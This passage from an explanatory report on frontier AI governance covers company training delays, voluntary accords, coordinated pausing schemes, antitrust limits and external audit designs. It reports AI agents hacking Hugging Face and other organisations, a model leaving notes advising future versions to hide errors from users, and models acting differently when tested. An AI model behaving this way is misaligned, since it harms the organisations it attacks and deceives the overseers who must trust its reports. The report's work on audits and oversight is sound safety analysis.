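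In the third measure, OpenAI halted the rollout of a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still named it as a model the company was holding back. Development continued, however, and by the end of November Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, was reporting that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. Holding back a release protects the public from that model, but the company can still use what it learned to build the next one.

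NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but OpenAI has given no figure. The company also had selfish reasons to stop, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and lost customers. A company that cared nothing about the wider risk might still have paused for repairs.

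### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said that no particular incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and could be stolen. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Claude models already on sale remain available. The delay was still in place when he wrote on 3 December, and Diario TI reports that Anthropic may extend it.

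Anthropic is also moving staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of technical staff had already moved, and more than 100 others will follow, including some who lead work on capabilities. These moves may matter more than the date of the training run, because a company that postponed a run but kept the same people working on capabilities could win back much of the lost time, especially if it used the idle chips for other experiments.

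Amodei concedes that six weeks is short compared with the gaps between developers. He puts the leading American companies a few months apart, and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. A company that led its nearest rival by three months would lose half that lead in a six-week delay if the rival kept going at the same speed. A second delay would use up the rest. A leading company can therefore slow down alone once or twice without falling behind, but not for the years that some critics want.

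Each week of delay may also set a company back further than it used to. According to a TechCrunch report that Diario TI cites, METR found that Anthropic's capability progress had almost doubled in speed over the past year, mainly because the company uses its own AI. Anthropic kept much of the evidence secret for commercial reasons. If the finding is right, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Anthropic also has to answer to new shareholders, since its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion.

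For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will voluntarily use it only for safety and alignment research. Amodei admits that this is far less than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

By a rough calculation, the rule slows development only a little. If a company takes 90 days to produce each new frontier model, stopping all capabilities research for 14 days would lengthen the cycle to 104 days, or by about 16%. The actual delay is shorter because staff can continue their research with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra help the new model would have given during those two weeks. That loss is small unless the new model is much better than the old one at AI research. The rule therefore slows development most in the case that worries people most, a sudden jump in the ability of AI to improve itself.

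Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He still rejects a full stop, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Earlier promises

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that pledge in February 2026, citing competitive pressure, but delayed a model anyway nine months later. The company was still willing to hold back, but outsiders no longer had a rule for predicting when it would, and rivals and regulators can't plan around a delay that depends on a chief executive's judgement.

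The pledge resembled one that 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can honour the promise by choosing lenient ones or by revising them.

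In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on their models' limits. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric based on eight commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above half. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

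These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company may protect its weights well but say little about how, because describing its defences would help attackers. A company that scored zero on that item may therefore have kept its commitment, but outsiders still couldn't tell two years after the commitment was made.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence continues this tradition of voluntary promises. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Trump had recently adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

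1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical harm. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
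4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Banks layer their risk controls in a similar way, so that one layer may catch a failure in another. But the accord sets no common standard for how strict the controls must be. One company could adopt weak controls and another strict ones, and both could pass an audit of whether the controls operate as designed. A company faces no penalty for skipping a layer or ignoring its auditor's findings, though Trump called the accord morally binding.

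Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that on legislation, the signatories agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. It adds that many AI developers already had internal safety teams, so part of the accord describes what those developers were doing before they signed.

The accord's effect is hard to detect. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had promised to do so 17 days before the accord. In November OpenAI said that an internal safety group and a board committee may review its training and deployment decisions, which is close to the accord's second and fourth layers, but it linked its stricter rules to the Hugging Face incident. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Two months later, OpenAI still said it was making major safety decisions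 without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

### Four ways to pause together

Several companies might manage a longer pause together than one could alone. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes how this could work. In their scheme, frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design a biological weapon. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. They also restrict access to similar models they have already released, and nobody publishes research that would help others reach the same capability. Work resumes once the developers understand the danger and have adequate safeguards.

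In every version of the scheme, a failed test triggers a pause, which lasts until the model reaches a safety threshold. The versions differ in who shares news of the failure, who enforces the pause and who decides that the model has reached the threshold.

| Version | How other developers learn of the failed test | Who enforces the pause | Who decides that it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Test results or incidents become public | Nobody, apart from public opinion and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
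| Mutual agreement | The developer tells the others | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | The regulator tells them | The regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the test for resuming harder than the one that triggers a pause. Otherwise a developer could retrain a model until it barely passed and resume with one almost as dangerous. They leave open where either threshold should lie and which models count as "similar". If only near-copies of the failed model count, rivals hardly have to stop, but if every frontier model counts, one failure halts the whole industry.

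The incidents of 2026 were a rough test of the public-pressure version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. According to KTVU's chronology, OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. Any of these might have triggered a joint pause, but each company dealt with its own case. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Public pressure can work only on what companies or journalists reveal, so it could not have pushed Google's rivals to respond during those four months.

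Under a mutual agreement, each developer would have to tell the others or pay a fine. But the developers would still be policing one another, and one of them could break the agreement and pay the fine. Alaga and Schuett doubted that companies would sign such a contract at all. They thought a shared outside auditor was more promising, because it would give every developer the same tests and see enough of each model to notice some breaches.

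The auditor would then have a lot of power. Its decisions could cost a company billions of dollars, and some would rest on judgement. If each developer hired its own auditor instead, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test, since the resulting pause would let it catch up. Alaga and Schuett also warn that eliciting a dangerous capability to test for it can be dangerous, as the ExploitGym run later showed.

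Only a legal duty binds a developer who never agreed to take part. But it would take the longest to set up, and a statute would be harder to correct than a contract if the tests turned out to measure the wrong thing.

### A letter asking for tools

By July 2026 many people inside the companies had concluded that voluntary restraint would not be enough. Their open letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

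Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories. Wildeford said they want to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party to verify that everyone is doing so, but don't want a pause.

Support was uneven. Mowshowitz reproduces a count made that evening by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

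| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

These are small shares of the workforce, but the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. No xAI employees signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, which required little of them because the letter called only for government action.

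Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers advanced AI likely to destroy humanity, thought the letter far too soft. He compared its signers to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and open their joint statement by praising the better commutes the bridge could bring. Mowshowitz shares much of his alarm but defends the wording as about the strongest that so many insiders would have signed.

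OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in the autumn, which partly contradicts the letter's premise. But those slowdowns lasted days or weeks, and the tools in the letter are for one long enough that a company would need to know what its rivals were doing.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in an essay that same month a US-led standards body that would test frontier models before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel those that break them.

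*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in mid-September, in talks that began before Amodei's call for a slowdown. The talks had evidently not produced a shared standard by 30 November, when OpenAI published its own proposal for one.

FINRA's power comes from the state. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI standards body without similar backing would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members faced no serious penalty. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can spot problems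 but can't by themselves change companies' behaviour.

Elon Musk suggested in September that American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals have the expertise, but they also have a motive to find fault and would see one another's secrets. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, having companies scrutinize each other was among the least popular proposals, although more respondents supported it than opposed it.

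### A common measure of capability

Any shared standard needs a measure that means the same thing at every company. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, which would rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first would concern monitorability, or how well people can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

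OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, while a probability of 1/4 gives a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, and it changes smoothly, whereas many other tests stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly.

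Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for a treaty between rivals. A model's perplexity depends on which text it has to predict and on how the developer divides that text into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits the measure is hard to compare between companies. It also doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

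OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity scores over time anyway. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale. But the scores would show rivals how far ahead or behind they are, and in some race models that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit is, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Amodei wants the law to settle these questions, whereas OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among the companies.

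### When restraint breaks antitrust law

An agreement among the companies could be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down together, which would leave subscribers with a worse product for their money. As evidence, they cite the July letter and the replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave on the day Amodei published his plan. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*.

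The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and under US law it isn't enough that rivals behave alike or praise the same essay. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators looks more like a commitment, but hosting an evaluator doesn't limit what a company produces. The July letter is also weak evidence, because US courts generally protect companies that jointly petition the government, even for measures that would reduce competition. A signed pact to postpone training runs would be much easier to challenge in court.

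The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these almost automatically, including deals between rivals to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it, and safety carries little weight in that judgment. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and left such arguments to Congress. The lawyers suing the AI companies make the same point, arguing that competitors may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal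 deal on AI*.

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that "limit or control" production, technical development or investment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

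That case gives a fair idea of which agreements between AI companies would be allowed, and the table applies it to the ones they are most likely to want.

| Agreement between rivals | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| To limit training, capability or release dates | High | It directly restricts output or technical development |
| To pause together after a failed test | High without government backing | It has the same effect, though for a shorter time and a clearer reason |
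| To exchange release plans or training schedules | High | Rivals could use the information to slow down in step |
| To develop shared test methods | Low if participation is open and use is voluntary | Each company still decides what to build and when |
| To exchange reports of incidents and security flaws | Low if they leave out prices and product plans | It helps each company fix problems without reducing competition |

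US authorities have already accepted something close to the last of these. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. EU guidance is similarly permissive about technical standards when anyone may take part, the process is transparent, and compliance is voluntary. The last condition creates a problem for safety, because companies can ignore the standards that carry the least antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring warn that even the regular meetings under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

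Alaga and Schuett hoped to avoid antitrust problems by having each developer sign a separate contract with a third party, though they stressed that they weren't antitrust experts. But in 2013 an American court found that Apple had used separate contracts with book publishers to organise a price-fixing conspiracy among them. A court could likewise find an agreement among AI developers if each one signs with the same auditor because it knows that its rivals are signing too.

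EU law allows such an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to let washing machine makers agree to stop producing the least efficient models. AI companies could argue that a short pause after a failed test is similar. An open-ended limit on capability would be harder to justify, because buyers would lose better products and the main benefit would be avoiding a disaster that might never have happened.

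American companies would need help from the government, and Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Justice Department can state in a letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a proposed agreement, but private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act gives companies stronger protection, a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved for national defence. Officials have to oversee the meetings, whereas Amodei suggested that the government need not take part.

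Congress could also pass an exemption for specified safety agreements, or create a body with powers like FINRA's. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to stock exchange rules fixing brokers' commissions, because Congress had put those rules under the SEC's supervision. A legal duty to pause would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since a company that stops on a regulator's orders has not made an agreement with its rivals.

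## What does an independent audit of an AI company examine?

A joint pause or a legal limit on how fast companies develop AI works only if someone outside a company can find out what happens inside it. People use "audit" for three ways of doing this: testing a model, checking a company's conduct against a written standard, and supervising the company from inside for months at a time.

Tests, audits and supervision would each have shown something different about the attack on Hugging Face. A test could have measured GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking skill, and another tester could have repeated it or run it on a rival's model. But a test of products on sale would have missed the unreleased research model. An auditor could have asked whether staff followed OpenAI's own procedures when they saw warnings in May and June. The answer would have revealed a broken or missing rule, though probably only after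 the attack. A supervisor could have noticed the agents' message board while they were using it, even if no test or rule mentioned message boards. But what a supervisor notices depends partly on luck and judgement, and outsiders can't easily check it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timeline of the Hugging Face attack supports it.

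Auditors who work inside a company still need good tests. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement on what the key risks are.

### The claims an auditor checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such audits. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check in which the auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organizations all now do this kind of work, so they know its difficulties but also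 stand to gain from more of it.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk. The claims in the table are invented examples.

| Risk | A claim an auditor might check |
|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | "Our safeguards block nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack." |
| Unintended behaviour | "Our agents stay within the systems we authorise them to use." |
| Theft or tampering | "No single employee can copy the model's weights." |
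| Wider social effects, such as addiction to AI | "Our chatbot does not encourage users to harm themselves." |

For each kind of risk, the auditor also compares the company's practice with its own policies, the regulations that apply to it and industry best practice. A company with lenient policies could pass an audit that measured it against those policies, as it could under the White House Accord.

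Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part properly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a filter might work well on a public chatbot while the company's own staff use the same model without it. The auditor therefore has to look at software, computing hardware and how people make decisions.

Audit findings also go out of date. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it was on 21 July, when the company was already expanding it, and published their summary three months later. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when any of those conditions no longer holds. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated checks on whatever changes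 daily.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about one system | The best existing practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
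| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and checks more claims directly | Greater confidence across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough to expose deliberate deception as well as error | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

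The level describes confidence in the findings, which may be bad. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company is unsafe.

A numerical example, with invented figures, shows what a higher level buys. Suppose that 70% of the safety claims companies make are true, and that a true claim passes an audit 95% of the time. A shallow audit also passes 60% of false claims, because the company chooses most of the evidence. A deep audit passes only 10% of them. The probability that a claim is true, given that it passed, is then

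- shallow audit: (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 79%
- deep audit: (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10) ≈ 96%.

Passing the shallow audit raises confidence only from 70% to 79%. An audit's depth also affects deterrence. In the two-company game, deterrence required (q − f) × F > 20, where q is the share of breaches the audit catches, f is the share of careful companies it wrongly accuses, and F is the fine. The shallow audit has q = 40% and f = 5%, so a fine of 50 gives 17.5, which is not enough. The deep audit has q = 90%, which gives 42.5 with the same f and fine.

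Ruling out deception is hard because the auditor must know that the company's records are complete and that the model under test is the one the company runs. Brundage and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research that would make AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically possible and affordable. Under their proposal, the leading developers would try AAL-3 methods first and AAL-4 methods later.

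Audits are difficult partly because companies won't hand over their most valuable secrets. One remedy in the paper is to let a few members of the audit team see sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another is to have an AI system analyse or summarise material that the company can't share directly. But then the auditor has to trust that AI system, which may be hard if the company built it.

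### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor can **query the finished model** to learn what a member of the public can get it to do. This requires few resources. If n independent attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, so 300 failures in a row suggest a rate below 1%. This holds only for attempts like the auditor's, and a determined attacker looks for unusual ones.

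Testing a version of the model without safeguards shows what it could do if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model and removed them. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that block some of its inputs and outputs. The more harm the model could do without these protections, the more the company's safety case depends on them and on keeping the weights secure.

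**Weights and internal activity** help an auditor judge whether a model is hiding something. An auditor with the weights can train a copy of the model further on a task and see whether it quickly shows an ability it had seemed to lack. Researchers can also look for patterns of internal activity that appear when a model treats a situation as a test, although finding none doesn't prove that the model is unaware of being tested. The raw chain of thought, the working a model writes before it answers, is an easier source of evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

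**Training records** show how a model came to behave as it does. They can reveal that the model saw the test questions in advance, which would make its scores meaningless, or that training rewarded it for cheating. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Testing only the finished model might never have revealed this.

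**Security systems** determine whether someone could steal the model and whether its agents could act undetected. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied both on site and kept their computers on the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the weaknesses they found, because those were in OpenAI's systems.

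**Staff interviews and incident logs** show whether a company does what it promises in its documents. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR interviewed key employees and read a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team. Auditors can also learn from interviews what else to look for. Logs show how quickly warnings reached someone who could act on them, but they contain only what the company noticed. A log with no incidents may mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitoring was poor, so an auditor also needs some of the raw monitoring data.

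Deeper access also creates risk, because evaluators can leak or lose the company secrets they learn. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Such incidents help explain why companies want outsiders to work on company computers.

### METR inside Anthropic

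On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had the kind of access Amodei had proposed, roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For one review in 2026, it used five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In March 2026, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems. The document reviews largely depended on METR knowing what to ask for, whereas embedded staff can come across things they did not know to ask about.

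According to Reuters, three kinds of information remain off limits: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model's neural network). Excluding customer data protects people who never agreed to take part, though it may also hide how customers misuse a model. Excluding privileged information could matter after an incident, because companies often ask lawyers to lead an investigation, which can make its records privileged. A change in architecture can also affect safety, for instance if a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR might see the effects of such a change but be unable to examine the cause.

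Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. METR had already done something similar in March, when it read the full text of another Anthropic sabotage report and judged the company's redactions against four criteria.

The arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

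| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. On the scale of Brundage and colleagues, its access looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, because METR sees much non-public information and can examine the company as a whole. That access would be hard to call AAL-4, because METR works on Anthropic's hardware and sees records that Anthropic keeps.

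METR set out its view of good terms on 14 October, the day before the announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Its list of posts up to 5 November has no separate account of the Anthropic arrangement, but includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on the risks of automating AI research (5 November). These reviews continue a series that began before the embedding, so their publication is weak evidence of what the new access adds. A report on a problem that Anthropic had not already written up would be better evidence.

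### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic led to a different arrangement. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations that would work on its premises in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

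Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how they will study whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them or their successors. They will ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and to assess the company's monitoring again. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but will also publish some findings.

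These assessors will see things that outsiders rarely do, including unreleased models and training data. But OpenAI limits each team to an agreed subject, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic can look at the company's risks and practices in general. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

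Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee will receive the full findings, but Transluce may not publish the results for any internal model. This leaves a large gap in what the public can learn, because the Hugging Face attack began with internal models.

Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data merely because the data would make OpenAI look bad.

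Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

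Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is much less demanding, and did not mention the pledge. Judging by the published terms, he is right that it falls short. OpenAI has arranged a set of focused investigations, which may well find important faults in what they cover, while METR's role at Anthropic is closer to continuous supervision.

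### A worked audit: biological weapons

Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon. This example, including its figures and findings, is invented.

The auditor has to make the claim precise before testing it. "Cannot help" might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but safeguards stop people from getting it. "Serious" also needs a comparison, since a person can learn a good deal from books and the internet. After some discussion, the company commits to the claim that, with its standard safeguards on, the model does not substantially raise the chance that someone without advanced training in biology could make a biological weapon, compared with using the internet alone.

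The auditor then asks for evidence:

- the company's written analysis of who might misuse the model and what it counts as "substantial" help
- the full results of every relevant test, including those the company left out of its public report
- records showing which version it tested and which it released
- records of the dangerous material it removed from the training data
- the design of the safeguards, and logs of requests that they blocked or missed
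- a list of customers and employees who can use the model with weaker safeguards
- rules on who can copy the weights, and reports of any security breaches
- draft internal reviews, and interviews with staff who disagreed with the conclusion.

To measure ability, the auditor runs the model without safeguards on new questions that outside experts have written and kept private, because the company's own questions may have appeared in its training data. The model scores well, but that doesn't show it can help a beginner succeed in practice, so the auditor next examines the company's experiment with people.

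In that experiment, 30 beginners used the model without safeguards and 30 used only the internet. All worked on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Nine people in the first group succeeded and six in the second, and the company reported "no significant difference". The observed difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of

10 ± 1.96 × √(30 × 70/30 + 20 × 80/30) ≈ 10 ± 22 points.

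The true effect could therefore range from a small hindrance to a 32-point increase, which would more than double the success rate. The study was too small to show that the model doesn't help. With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 17 points, which would show that the model helps. The auditor doesn't have time to repeat the study at that size, and concludes that the claim must rest on the safeguards.

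Next the auditor sends 2,000 varied dangerous requests to the released model, and four get a useful answer. That is a failure rate of 0.2%, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, which cuts the chance to about 4% per account. Someone with 25 accounts would still have about a 63% chance, unless the company noticed that one person was behind all of them. One useful answer is far from enough to build a weapon, so these figures measure the chance of getting past the safeguards, not the chance of an attack.

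The records show two more gaps in the company's testing. The company ran its main tests on a version two weeks older than the one it released, so the auditor repeats the most important ones on the released version and gets similar results. The company also never tested the model with the weaker filters that some approved research customers use.

Accountants would recognise the choice the auditor now faces. They give a "qualified" opinion when accounts are sound except in specified respects, an "adverse" one when the accounts are seriously wrong, and a "disclaimer" when they lack the evidence to judge. A qualified conclusion here might read:

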